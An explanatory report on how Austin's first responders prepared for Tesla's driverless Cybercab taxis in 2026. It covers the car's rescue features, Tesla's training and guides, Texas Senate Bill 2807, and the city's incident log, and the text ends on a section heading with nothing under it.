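# How Austin's first responders trained to handle Tesla Cybercabs at crashes, road closures and storms

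## The Cybercab and the Austin agencies that respond to emergencies

The Tesla Cybercab is a two-seat, self-driving electric taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. On 30 September, with severe weather in the forecast, the television station FOX 7 Austin reported that the city's first responders had recently completed training on the car (Leh, 2026, *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*). They belong to three agencies: the Police Department, the Fire Department, and Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services (EMS), which runs the ambulances.

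### The car

Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), a 38-page manual for rescuers, is the fullest public description of the car. A crew can identify a Cybercab by its gold color, light bars, large wheel covers and lack of side mirrors. Cars in passenger service also have "Cybercab" written on their sides and trunk lid. Pressing a button on the B-pillar, the upright just behind each of the two doors, opens that door, which swings outward and upward on a powered strut. Without power, the door is heavy and will not stay up by itself.

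Inside, a large central touchscreen replaces many ordinary switches. Passengers can open the doors from buttons in its bottom corners, although each door also has a handle, and the powered seats move only from the screen. The screen, seats, windows and door locks all run on a low-voltage (48-volt) supply whose battery sits under the hood. Tesla warns that this supply may fail after a collision, which would disable the touchscreen. Even a working screen may be hard to use at a crash. *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* (Chemello, 2026) lists gloved, sweaty or dirty hands and damage to the car among the problems that could keep a firefighter from using it.

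A separate 400-volt battery powers the wheels, and its casing is the cabin floor. Rescuers isolate that battery by cutting the first responder loop, a low-voltage cable under the hood with a second cutting point behind the right-hand seat. The cut also removes power from the airbag circuit.

Tesla's system navigates with cameras alone. Condon's Associated Press article *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’* (2026) notes that Tesla's rivals Waymo and Zoox also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla asks responders to "cage" a Cybercab by placing objects around it so that it does not drive off. Because the car relies on cameras, the objects have to be where the cameras can see them.

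Tesla rates the Cybercab at Level 4 on the six-level automation scale of SAE International, an engineering body. A Level 4 car does all the driving and brings itself to a safe stop if something fails, with no human standing by, but only within its operating conditions, meaning the roads, hours and weather in which the operator says it is designed to drive. While the Cybercab is driving itself, it is in Autonomous Mode and may start moving from a standstill without warning. It also moves quietly. The guide warns that the car can restart instantly until somebody has shut it down completely.

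A few Cybercabs have a steering wheel and pedals, which Tesla fitted to test safety systems. Tesla asks responders to call the company before they touch one of these cars. The driver's front airbag is inside the steering wheel, and there is extra cabling, so parts of the layout would be unfamiliar to a rescuer who has learned the ordinary one.

### The Robotaxi service and its two kinds of car

Tesla's driverless ride service, Robotaxi, uses two models, the Cybercab and the Model Y. The Model Y is an ordinary sport-utility vehicle with a steering wheel, pedals and a driver's seat. Robotaxi started in Austin in June 2025 with only Model Ys, and at first a safety driver rode along to take over if something went wrong. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin without safety drivers in early 2026. Riders order either car through the same phone app.

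If a Model Y stops in the wrong place, a police officer could use its controls to move it, though the officer may first have to get the car to accept them. A Cybercab in passenger service has two passenger seats and a screen, but no controls for a person to drive it.

### How many there are, and where

The launch was small. Condon described dozens of Cybercabs going out onto Austin's streets on 3 September, before an invitation-only event that evening. Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* reported that Tesla had by then listed 45 of them under its state authorization, and that federal regulators were investigating whether the design meets national safety standards. The fleet-tracking site Platform Aeronaut keeps a copy of the state's list from 1 September as its *Texas registry* (2026). It shows the same 45 Cybercabs and 269 Model Ys, so roughly one in seven of Tesla's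 driverless cars in Texas was a Cybercab at the start.

That proportion did not last, and by 11 October Tesla was announcing more than 300 Cybercabs in service in Austin, according to EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026). In mid-November the company added 200 to the state list in a single day, bringing the Texas total to 773 and putting Cybercabs ahead of Model Ys for the first time in the figures given here. It added another 285 on 26 November, and the total was 1,107 by the end of the month, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026).

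These state totals are a poor guide to how many Cybercabs an Austin crew is likely to meet. The mid-November count comes from *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), an account of the Texas records by the Chinese technology site IT之家, which cautions that registration shows neither where a car will run nor whether it has started carrying passengers. Hale found that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107. Riders will miss some cars, so the number on the road is probably between the two. Austin also no longer has all of them, since Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* reported on 19 November that the car had begun service there. The latest count for Austin alone is therefore still Tesla's own "more than 300" from October, which is more than six times the launch fleet and was reached in under six weeks.

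The cars are supposed to stay inside a geofence, a boundary set in software. In June 2025 it covered a small area around downtown and South Congress Avenue. It covered about 272 square miles by early 2026, 443 in November and 689 by the start of December, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). These areas are for the whole Robotaxi service, including Model Ys, and enthusiasts have found parts of the latest area where they could not book a ride.

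Still, 689 square miles is about twice the area of the city of Austin. Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the December extension took in the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. Both suburbs have their own police and fire departments, so training Austin's three agencies does not by itself prepare a Round Rock crew for a Cybercab blocking its way.

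### What police, fire and EMS do

The three agencies often go to the same emergency, and each needs something different from the cars around it.

At a crash, police officers close lanes, steer traffic past the wreck and establish what happened. Firefighters chock the vehicle so that it cannot roll, deal with fire or live cables, and cut people out when the doors will not open. EMS medics treat the injured, decide who needs a hospital first and drive them there. Much of this depends on the vehicle staying where it is. Before leaning into a car, a medic needs to know that it will not roll and, if it is a Cybercab, that it will not drive off.

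Closing a road is mostly police work. The city can plan ahead for a parade or a festival and set out barricades, but a closure for a gas leak or a house fire may begin with one officer parking a patrol car across the lane. Fire hoses may be lying across the road behind that officer, and ambulances will need a clear way out, so a car that strays in can delay the fire department and EMS even if it doesn't hit anything.

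Creeks in Austin flood quickly after heavy rain, and many local roads run through them at low-water crossings, where the road dips close to the streambed. Police and other city staff block the crossings. Firefighters with swift-water training rescue people whose cars are caught in the water, and EMS medics, some of whom also have water-rescue training, treat them once they are out. It helps when drivers turn around at the barricades, because anyone who drives past one may need a rescue crew that someone else is waiting for.

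### What changes when there is no driver

All of this assumes that the car has a driver. After a crash, police normally start by questioning the driver, who can tell them how it happened, how many people were in the car and whether anyone is hurt. A Cybercab passenger can answer some of these questions but may not have been watching the road. Often there is no passenger either, because the cars travel empty between fares.

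Officers also direct traffic with hand signals, such as a raised palm or a sweep of the arm toward a side street. Drivers usually understand these signals, and one who doesn't can roll down a window and ask. A driverless car has to recognize them with cameras and software, and the officer can't look at a driver's face to see whether a signal was understood.

First responders can ask the driver of an ordinary car to pull out of the way, but a passenger can't move a Cybercab because it has no steering wheel. *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Texas firefighters have asked federal regulators to make manufacturers include a steering wheel in self-driving cars. The problem predates the Cybercab. Texas's 2026 rules, which require emergency response plans from driverless fleets, followed incidents in which robotaxis had blocked first responders,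 according to *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026).

An empty Cybercab at the curb, unlike an ordinary car with no driver, may be about to leave for its next fare. Tesla therefore tells crews never to assume that the car is off.

### Tesla's substitute for a driver

Because the Cybercab has no driver, responders contact Robotaxi Support, Tesla's remote staff, who are available around the clock by telephone or through the speakers and microphones on the car's B-pillars. An officer can ask them to immobilize the car, unlock it or open its doors. This requires a working connection, and Tesla says crews who cannot get through should cage the car before doing anything else with it. Cutting the low-voltage power during a rescue also disables the car's speakers and microphones, so the crew then needs another way to talk to Tesla.

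Tesla gives first responders instructions in two kinds of document. The interaction plan, which Tesla files with the Texas Department of Public Safety, covers how to deal with its driverless cars in general. An emergency response guide covers rescue, power shutdown, fire, flooding and towing for a single model.

Tesla gave Austin's responders guides and held training sessions before the September launch, Axios reported. The guides are good evidence of what Tesla wants crews to do, but much weaker evidence that anyone in Austin has practiced the steps or that the steps work on a wet road at night with an injured passenger inside. The Cybercab guide is marked version 001 and dated 8 June 2026, nearly three months before the first public ride, so its instructions cannot be based on rescues from Cybercabs in passenger service.

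## What the training covered and how it compares with recommended practice

Little is known about who attended the Cybercab training in Austin or what they practiced.

### The 2026 sessions

Axios reported at the launch that Tesla had "held trainings" with the city's first responders, so there was more than one session before 3 September. Axios mentioned guidance on crashes and other emergencies in the same sentence, but that sentence covers both the sessions and Tesla's written guides, so the guidance could have come in either. On 15 September, Chemello likewise wrote that firefighters and other responders had time with Tesla to learn how to deal with the car in an emergency before it went onto public roads.

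Leh's report of recently completed training appeared on 30 September, almost four weeks after the launch. It may describe the same sessions, since four weeks ago is still fairly recent and training several shifts can take a while, or it may describe a later round for people who missed the first. The sources don't show which. If training continued after the launch, some crews may have worked among Cybercabs for days or weeks before they took it.

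Tesla ran the sessions before the launch, but it is unknown whether it also ran the training that Leh reported. The exact dates, location, session length and number of attendees are also unknown. Axios and Leh both wrote of "first responders", a term that normally covers police, fire and EMS, but it is unknown how many came from each agency.

The most important missing detail is how many people were trained, because all three agencies work in shifts around the clock and any crew on duty might encounter a stalled Cybercab. Tesla may have taught every crew in the city, only the people who were free that day, or a handful of instructors who then taught their colleagues. "Completed training" could describe any of these. Without a headcount, we also can't compare the scale of Tesla's training with that of Waymo, which has trained responders in other Texas cities.

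It is also unclear whether the trainees worked with a real Cybercab. Tesla offers in-person or virtual training to any agency that asks by email, according to its page *First Responder Information for Robotaxi*, so it does not always bring a car. In June 2026, the page listed documents only for the Model Y. The best hint that Austin's firefighters had seen the Cybercab up close comes from Matthew McElearney, a fire department official whose NBC News interview Wilkins relayed. McElearney knew that the touchscreen controls for moving the car are slow, and said they take "training or maybe some finesse to operate." This suggests he had watched the controls in use or tried them, though he could have learned this from a good briefing.

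Firefighters can learn in a virtual session where the second cutting point for the first responder loop is, but they need an actual Cybercab to feel how heavy its door is without power and to practice finding the cable behind the right-hand seat in the dark.

Crashes are the only kind of emergency that Axios said the crews practiced for. There is no evidence on whether they also practiced for road closures. Storms are harder to judge, because Leh's headline mentions the training alongside the approaching weather. The weather more likely prompted the story than featured in the training, since forecasters can see severe weather coming only some days ahead and the training was already over when the report appeared.

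San Antonio has disclosed more about its own training. A city spokesperson, Brian Chasnoff, told the Texas Tribune (2026) in March that police and firefighters there had learned what to do when a driverless car stops responding, how to contact the company for immediate help, and how to redirect cars away from an incident. Waymo had met with each department in late 2025 to introduce them to its cars. If Austin described its Cybercab sessions in similar detail, that would answer several of the questions above. Dallas officials told the Tribune they were still working out their protocols.

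### What Austin's crews already knew

Austin's responders had some training on driverless cars before 2026. In July 2023 the fire department announced on social media that members of all three agencies had trained the week before on incidents involving these cars, according to KXAN's *Austin first responders train to respond to autonomous car incidents* (2023). The announcement followed drivers' complaints about two driverless cars that had stopped in the street. Both belonged to Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, which said its cars are designed to stop this way for safety.

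On 20 September 2023 Cruise made some of its cars available so that police, fire and EMS could get to know them. City officials had spent the summer trying to arrange it. At the end of August McElearney, then a training captain in the fire department's special operations, wrote to Cruise that "you don't respond in a timely manner," according to an email Axios obtained and quoted in *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles*. Cruise replied that it had spent months enlarging its training team and had already hosted other sessions that year. It had also given the city a video guide, staff phone numbers and instructions for taking control of a car. Waymo's cars were also on Austin's streets by then, but neither account mentions a session on them.

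Two fire department reports from the same month suggest how much such training can do. On 9 September, a suspected drunk driver hit a Cruise car in East Austin. Cruise's own employees could not put the car into manual mode, so a tow truck had to remove it. Four days later, five Cruise cars got stuck among crowds at an intersection that the city had closed to let people leave an amphitheater. Responders called the company's number, gained manual control and steered the cars out. "Not fast, but it worked," the report concluded. In both cases, the outcome depended at least as much on the company and its equipment as on the crew. What responders learned about steering a car out by hand also doesn't apply to the Cybercab.

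It is less clear when Tesla's own training in Austin began. Notebookcheck's *Tesla is training first responders for tricky Cybercab encounters on public roads*, apparently from late 2024, described it as already under way. Yet in May 2025 Andre Jordan, who led special operations at the fire department, told Fortune (2025) that Tesla had promised hands-on sessions and detailed guidebooks but had not yet delivered them. The training Notebookcheck described may have been a briefing. Jordan had just attended a test on a closed neighborhood street, where Tesla drove one of its robotaxis alongside emergency vehicles while members of the city's working group on driverless cars watched. The car was probably a Model Y, the only model in the Robotaxi service when it opened a month later. The test would have shown officials how the car behaved near an emergency vehicle, but it gave crews no practice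 in handling the car.

The best evidence that Austin's preparation works in practice is an incident at the start of March 2026, when a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), a police officer talked to the company through the car's speaker system, and after at least a minute the car drove into a parking garage. Capt. Christa Stedman of Austin-Travis County EMS said that the car had briefly interfered with one ambulance's access and that the officer had followed established protocol.

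That protocol is close to Tesla's for the Cybercab, since officers can also reach Robotaxi Support through the car's speakers. So some of what Austin's police learned for Waymo should be useful with Tesla's cars. But this example involved only one officer and one incident, and the method worked because someone at the company answered.

### What the guidance recommends

Texas has its own advice, which grew out of a 20-month project led by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute and described in *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers reviewed the literature and crash data, interviewed people in the field, analyzed policy, and collected operators' interaction plans. They also compiled the rules on such plans from 13 other states and the European Union. On 30 April 2024 they held a summit for first responders and driverless-car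 companies, where Cruise and Waymo demonstrated their cars. One keynote speaker was a Lieutenant William White, and an Austin police lieutenant of the same name had worked with McElearney on driverless cars the year before.

The project found gaps in knowledge, operational difficulties and weaknesses in policy. It produced two handbooks for responders, one on recognizing the different driverless cars and one on what to do in particular situations. For the next stage, Trefz and colleagues listed validation, training, best practices for interaction plans, and revision. Since they included validation, they evidently thought their advice still needed testing.

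The second handbook is the Texas Department of Transportation's *Texas First Responder Guide for Interactions with Automated Vehicles (AVs)* (2025). It covers 19 scenarios, and for each it describes the situation, identifies the responders concerned and lists recommended steps. The project team built these lists from existing police, fire and EMS procedures and from operators' plans, and used blue for the steps it added for driverless cars. The recommendations leave room for local rules.

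Eight of the scenarios concern trucks, cars with a safety driver, or ordinary cars with driver assistance. The other 11 could all arise with a Cybercab:

- stopping a driverless car for a traffic violation, or pursuing one
- disabling one in an emergency
- dealing with an incapacitated passenger
- responding to a crash, freeing the people inside, fighting a battery fire and filling in the state crash report
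- moving or towing a car that is damaged, broken down or badly parked
- directing a driverless car when road conditions are abnormal, and directing traffic in a school zone where there are driverless cars

The guide also has a page of advice for cities that expect a driverless-car company to arrive. It recommends that they ask the company for its guides and for training, and pass its emergency contact details to crews and dispatch centers. They should also set up a task force that meets regularly with the company, and talk to cities that already have such cars. They should consider keeping a log of incidents, telling the company which places its cars should avoid, such as fire stations and hospital entrances, and having a way to request temporary geofences. The advice sets no minimum length for the training, no attendance target and no requirement that a car be present.

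Both Texas documents predate Tesla's Robotaxi service. Trefz and colleagues confirm their information only up to April 2025, two months before the service opened. The guide also warns cities that an operator may have no interaction plan because Texas did not require one. That warning is out of date because the state's 2026 rules require emergency response plans, as EMS1 reported. But the project team did consider cars like the Cybercab, since the guide includes a diagram of a driverless passenger car with no driver's compartment.

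SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for First Responder Interactions* (2024) is a 26-page industry document on Level 4 and Level 5 fleet cars. AVSC stands for the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. The document was first published in 2020, and the 2024 revision reordered its cases by severity of risk. It sorts responders' possible interactions into direct, indirect and informational ones. It also gives companies a standard framework for writing an interaction plan, so it is more useful for judging Tesla's paperwork than for judging a training session.

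### How Austin compares

The table sets Austin's preparation for the Cybercab against these recommendations. "Unknown" means that there is no good evidence either way.

| Recommendation | What is known about Austin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Get the company's guides | Tesla supplied guides before the launch | Met |
| Have the company train crews | Tesla held sessions before the launch | Met, but how many crews it reached is unknown |
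| Give crews and dispatchers the company's emergency contacts | Tesla's guides direct crews to Robotaxi Support | Met for crews with the guides, unknown for dispatchers |
| Meet with the company through a task force | The city's working group has discussed the Cybercab with Tesla since October 2024 | Met |
| Learn from other cities | Fire officials consulted San Francisco's in 2023 | Met for driverless cars in general |
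| Keep a log of incidents | The city had recorded 230 problems with driverless cars by March 2026 | Met |
| Be able to request temporary geofences | The city emails companies during large incidents | Met, but whether the sessions covered it is unknown |
| Prepare for crashes | Tesla gave guidance on crashes, in the sessions or the guides | Met in outline |
| Prepare to disable the car, free passengers, fight a battery fire and tow | Tesla's Cybercab guide has instructions | Unknown whether anyone practiced them |
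| Prepare to direct the car around abnormal road conditions and in school zones | No account of the sessions mentions it | Unknown |
| Prepare for traffic stops, pursuits, incapacitated passengers and crash reports | No account of the sessions mentions it | Unknown |
| Have an interaction plan that follows the industry framework | Tesla has a plan | Unknown whether it follows the framework |

No row is marked "unmet," but that is only weak evidence that the training followed recommended practice. Marking an item "unmet" would require evidence that Tesla or the city left it out, and nobody has described the sessions in enough detail to show that.

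Austin does well on organization. The city has the guides, a forum for raising problems with Tesla, and a record of what has gone wrong. Nearly all the unknowns concern what an individual firefighter, medic or officer can do with the car. For rescue work, a crew that missed the training could at least study Tesla's Cybercab guide at the station.

Police officers may be less well served, because the Cybercab guide is for rescuers and tow crews. For a traffic stop or a pursuit, an officer would need Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* or would have to have learned the procedure in a training session. An earlier version of the plan explains how to tell whether the car is driving itself, which an officer needs to know in almost any encounter. A blue steering-wheel icon on the touchscreen means that it is, and a gray one means that it could start driving itself again.

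The crash report is a smaller matter, but it comes up at nearly every collision. The Texas form has fields for whether a vehicle is automated and what level of automation was engaged. Officers need to know before they arrive at a Cybercab crash that Tesla rates the car at Level 4, which would take a minute or two to teach. Without that training, the state's crash data could contain errors in the cases regulators want to study.

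The guidance itself is weak on flooding. None of the 19 scenario titles in the state guide mentions water, and the closest is the one on abnormal road conditions. Tesla's Cybercab guide has about a page on submersion, compared with roughly ten on disabling hazards, and that page deals with a car already in the water. Austin could therefore have followed the state's list and Tesla's guide completely and still left crews with little preparation for a Cybercab heading toward a flooded crossing.

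In April 2026, well before the Cybercab arrived, the city's responders complained that driverless cars failed to avoid flooded areas, did not understand hand signals and did not stay away from active scenes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. Training police officers cannot correct these driving faults, but it can teach officers how to respond to them, such as by calling the company or blocking the road more thoroughly.

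An exercise with real cars would be more useful here than a briefing because it would test the car as well as the crew. Tesla's closed-street test in May 2025 was a small step toward such an exercise. Matt Holmes, a fire department battalion chief, said in the same FOX 7 story that responders had offered to do training scenarios. It is not known whether they have run any with a Cybercab.

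## How Tesla coordinated with the city and what Texas law requires

Texas cities cannot regulate driverless cars, so Tesla took part in Austin's meetings, street test and training voluntarily. State law required Tesla to write an interaction plan for first responders, but only from May 2026.

### First contacts

The city deals with driverless-car companies through its AV Safety Working Group, which includes members from the police and fire departments, EMS, the airport, and Transportation and Public Works. The group exchanges procedures with the companies, helps arrange training and collects data, according to Austin Journal's *Austin hosts second annual autonomous vehicle stakeholder meeting*. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Looks To Austin To Launch Robotaxi Services* dates the group to 2023, the year Cruise's cars were stopping in Austin's streets.

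Tesla approached the group early. A Tesla employee had been in touch since at least May 2024 about what the city would expect on safety, according to a Bloomberg report on emails obtained through public records requests, which Reuters summarized that December. Tesla was still choosing a Texas city to start in, according to OODA Loop's *Tesla Sounds Out Austin Officials About Long-Promised Driverless Fleets*. It unveiled the Cybercab prototype in October 2024, and city officials told Axios that the working group had discussed the car with Tesla ever since. That gave the two sides almost two years before the first public ride, though there is no public account of what they discussed.

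The emails may also explain why accounts conflict about when Tesla's training in Austin began. Drive Tesla Canada wrote that Tesla had asked the city about a training event on 5 December 2024, while Notebookcheck and The Washington Times (2024) reported that Tesla had already held training. Websites summarizing one another could easily have misreported a question about an event as a completed session. *Questions swirl as Tesla nears Austin launch day* (Mathews, 2025), the Fortune article that quoted Andre Jordan, reported that no training had taken place by May 2025. This account is probably more reliable because Mathews had also obtained emails and had questioned the departments directly.

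On 25 March 2025, Tesla showed a vehicle at the city's annual meeting on driverless cars, alongside Volkswagen, Waymo and Zoox. First responders attended, along with state and federal officials. City staff call the display of cars a "petting zoo", which suggests that attendees could walk around the cars rather than practice on them.

### The May 2025 test and the missing guide

The closed-street test with emergency vehicles followed in May, probably on Monday the 19th. Tesla also explained its preliminary launch plans at the test. Jordan said Tesla had made four changes to those plans that reassured the fire department, but would not describe them because they were Tesla's business information.

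The department still had no guide to the cars, and neither did the transportation department. Two days after the test, a transportation department spokesman told Mathews that the city did not know what level of automation Tesla was testing. Waymo and Zoox say they contact a city's responders before they start testing there. Jordan nonetheless believed Tesla's promises. He said Tesla had done what it said it would, though he added, "I don't know if they've met all their timelines."

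Another reason for Jordan not to worry was that Tesla's first robotaxis were essentially Model Ys, which crews already knew from ordinary crashes. That experience would not have helped with the Cybercab, whose doors, cabin and cable layout were new to them.

The oldest Robotaxi interaction plan now in circulation, Tesla's version 1.2, is dated 21 August 2025, two months after the service opened. Judging by the version number, there were earlier versions, so the city may have received one by opening day. The next version, which Tesla filed with the state, is dated 27 April 2026. It adds a first-responder phone line with an Austin area code, the offer of a liaison, and a windshield code that officers can scan to read the plan.

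The April plan also changes how an officer can tell that the car is driving itself. The touchscreen now shows the words SELF-DRIVING in blue, instead of the blue steering-wheel icon in the August version. An officer who had learned only the icon could fail to see it and wrongly conclude that the car was safe to approach. Each department therefore needs someone to watch for new versions of the plan and tell the crews about them.

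Both versions define a Robotaxi as a Model Y. Tesla's rescue guide for the Cybercab followed on 8 June 2026, but the date of its interaction plan for the car is less certain. In early June the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the web page where the state posts these plans, listed 18, including one for "Tesla Robotaxi" but none for the Cybercab. Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab Joins Texas AV Registry*, a post on a vendor's blog, reported that a Cybercab plan had been added by 29 June. Its source was a social media account, so this is weak evidence, but the timing is plausible. If the report is correct, Austin's departments would have had the plan for about two months before the launch.

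### What Senate Bill 2807 requires

Texas first barred cities from regulating driverless cars in 2017. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, keeps that ban and gives the state a larger role. A company that carries passengers or goods for money without a human driver now needs an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. It must also have given the Department of Public Safety an interaction plan. The plan has to explain:

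- how to reach a support specialist who is available whenever the car is operating
- how to move the car off the road and tow it safely
- how to recognize that the car is driving itself

The company must also include any other information about hazards that it considers necessary. The law does not provide for the Department of Public Safety to approve the plan, and it does not require the company to train anyone.

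The Department of Motor Vehicles published draft rules in July 2025, and Austin prepared comments on them. The law took effect on 1 September, but the last of the rules did not take effect until 27 February 2026. Companies then had 90 days to comply, so the state could not enforce the requirements until 28 May. By then, Robotaxi had been carrying passengers in Austin for eleven months.

A company gets an authorization mostly by signing statements. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, an applicant must affirm that its cars can obey traffic law, carry a recording device, have a driving system that complies with federal law, and can bring themselves to a safe stop if that system fails. The cars must also be registered and insured. The authorization has no fee and does not expire, and the department must approve any complete application.

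### Why the Cybercab needed no new approval

The authorization belongs to the company and covers whatever cars the company lists. Tesla's took effect on 24 May 2026, four days before the deadline. At that time, its interaction plan covered only the Model Y. Adding a different model did not require a new application, and the department told Axios that Tesla could add Cybercabs without getting approval or giving advance notice. The law requires a company to report material changes to its paperwork within 30 days after the change. Tesla acted sooner, and its 45 Cybercabs were on the state's list by 1 September, two days before the first public ride.

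Texas normally requires ride-hailing cars to have four doors, but the Legislature exempted driverless cars in Senate Bill 2807. Without this exemption, the rule would have barred the two-door Cybercab from ride-hailing.

The interaction plan was the one document that Tesla arguably had to file before selling rides in the Cybercab. Texas law requires a plan for how responders should interact with "the automated motor vehicle" being operated, and instructions for moving a Model Y by its steering wheel would be no use for a car without one. Tesla did not need anyone to approve the plan's contents. Separately, federal regulators are investigating whether the Cybercab's design meets federal standards. Texas relies on Tesla's own statement that it does.

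### What the state and the city can do about a bad operator

Operating commercially without an authorization or a filed plan is a Class B misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense. The state can also suspend, restrict or revoke an authorization, but how fast it can act depends on the reason.

If a company fails to update its paperwork, the Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend it immediately. Suspending a company for unsafe driving takes longer, because the department must first find that a car is not in safe operating condition and that its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It then notifies the company and gives it a "reasonable period" to fix the fault. If the company doesn't, the department issues a decision, and the company has ten days to ask for a review, which may take the department another ten. The suspension begins only after that. If the company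 asks for a hearing before an administrative court and the hearing isn't held within 60 days, the suspension ends automatically.

Much of what first responders complain about probably falls below that threshold. A Cybercab that ignores an officer's hand signal or blocks a lane at a closed road is a nuisance and could sometimes be worse, but it would be hard to show in advance that serious injury was likely. The department's handout for police, the *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026), says the department "may only act" in cases that could result in serious bodily injury.

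Police can still enforce traffic law against driverless cars. With no driver to ticket, Austin's officers file a complaint with the court instead, as city employee Kristin Bray explained to a transportation commission in August 2025 (Bray's *Autonomous Vehicle Update*). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council presented with update on driverless cars* reported only three citations across all companies by that summer.

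| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| City of Austin | Meet with companies, log incidents, ask for geofences | Cannot license, restrict or ban driverless cars |
| Austin police | Cite companies for traffic and parking violations | Cannot take an operator off the road |
| Texas Department of Public Safety | Collect interaction plans, enforce traffic law | Has no duty to approve the plans |
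| Texas Department of Motor Vehicles | Authorize, restrict, suspend or revoke | For unsafe driving, needs actual or likely serious injury |

### The city's record of incidents

Austin also keeps a public log of problems with driverless cars. Residents report them by calling 311, the city's non-emergency number, and city departments submit reports too. Transportation staff compile the reports and update an online dashboard on Mondays. They also pass the reports to the companies and look for places where problems recur. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page warns that nobody validates the reports and that the log leaves out incidents posted only on social media.

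The log has gaps even for crashes. The Texas Tribune reported that the city recorded two collisions involving driverless cars in 2024. The Tribune's own count of federal filings for Austin that year was fewer than two dozen, which presumably means well over two.

By early September 2026, the log had ten entries for Tesla since June 2025, and the city had classed seven of them as safety concerns. Axios cited reports that Tesla's cars had failed to yield at a crosswalk, run a flashing red light and driven the wrong way on a temporarily one-way street. The last was the most relevant to first responders, since they also change the direction of traffic at short notice. The newest entry came from a pedestrian who said that an empty Robotaxi nearly hit them on South Congress Avenue on 2 September, the day before the Cybercab launch.

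Most of the ten probably involved Model Ys. Ten is the latest published count for Tesla alone, and it dates from before the Cybercab fleet grew from dozens to hundreds. The weekly dashboard would be the place to check for any change since then.

Tesla's ten entries, compared with the city's 230 for all companies by March 2026, are not evidence that its cars are unusually safe. The 230 go back to 2023, two years before Robotaxi existed, and Tesla also had far fewer cars. Bray's figures for August 2025 were about 20 for Tesla and more than 100 for Waymo. In spring 2026 Tesla still had fewer than 40, most of them with a human monitor on board, according to Audacy, while Waymo was serving 140 square miles of the city.

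A fair comparison requires the number of miles each company drove in Austin over the same period. If one company has 10 reports in 200,000 miles and another has 100 in 5 million, the second has ten times as many reports but only 20 per million miles, compared with 50 for the first. Mileage is also needed to compare one company's reports over time. Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) noted that Tesla's federal crash reports had dropped from five in one monthly filing to one in the next, and that without mileage nobody could tell whether the cars had become safer or had driven less.

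Even with mileage data, the city's log would be biased, because callers have to know which company's car they saw. Jen Weaver, a member of the city's Downtown Commission, told Urbanize Austin that the companies should mark their cars more distinctly for this reason. A Model Y looks much like thousands of private cars, but people are unlikely to mistake a Cybercab, a gold two-seater with no mirrors, for anything else. Complaints about Tesla could therefore rise as Cybercabs replace Model Ys, even if the driving stays the same.

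### Cooperation and its limits

The case for voluntary cooperation is that Austin got most of what it asked for without any power to demand it. Tesla joined the working group's discussions more than a year before it carried a passenger, and it supplied guides and training before the Cybercab launch. In early August 2025, Bray told the commission that the city expects companies to keep their cars 1,000 feet from an emergency for one hour. Tesla's plan of 21 August offers a geofence of the same size and duration, which may reflect the city's preferences or only a standard that several companies use. Either way, the city and Tesla are working to the same numbers. Supporters can also cite how quickly an officer cleared the Waymo that blocked an ambulance in March 2026.

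The opposing view is that Tesla decides what the city learns and when. In May 2025 the fire department had to trust that a guide was coming, and the transportation department acknowledged that it could not require one before the launch. Outsiders had even less information. Engadget's *Tesla is reportedly blocking the city of Austin from releasing Robotaxi records* reports that when Reuters asked for two years of communications between Tesla and the city, Tesla opposed their release as confidential business information and the city took no position. Karmactive's *Tesla Blocks Austin Robotaxi Records as Waymo Already Operates in City* quotes council member Zo Qadri complaining about companies "using these public roads as a testing ground".

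A guide or a training day takes little effort from Tesla, so providing one is a weak test of its willingness to cooperate. Waymo faced a harder test in November 2025, when Austin's school district asked it to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours because its cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo refused, a district police official told the Texas Tribune. It updated its software that month, but violations continued, and the district had issued 25 tickets by March, all of which Waymo paid on time. There is no public record of Austin asking Tesla for as large a concession, so it is unknown how Tesla would respond if, for example, the city wanted every Cybercab off the road before a storm.

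Senate Bill 2807 now makes it an offense for a company to open a driverless service without an interaction plan, as Tesla seemed about to do in May 2025. But a company can satisfy the law with a poor plan and no training. In Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026), published a month before the rules became enforceable, first responders and University of Texas researchers argued that the state should also keep checking the cars' safety after allowing them on the road. McElearney said that responders had repeatedly raised the same problems.

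## How to stop a Cybercab and keep it still

The interaction plan that Texas law requires is also where police can learn how to pull a Cybercab over. SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab* quotes Tesla's plan for the Cybercab from a copy that it credits to the Department of Public Safety. The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* quotes more of it, mostly on how the car behaves and what its lights mean. Those passages match Tesla's April 2026 plan for the Model Y almost word for word, so the Model Y plan's numbered steps for a traffic stop probably apply to the Cybercab too, with a few differences. The steps for immobilizing the car come from the Cybercab's own rescue guide.

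### Why a stationary Cybercab may still drive off

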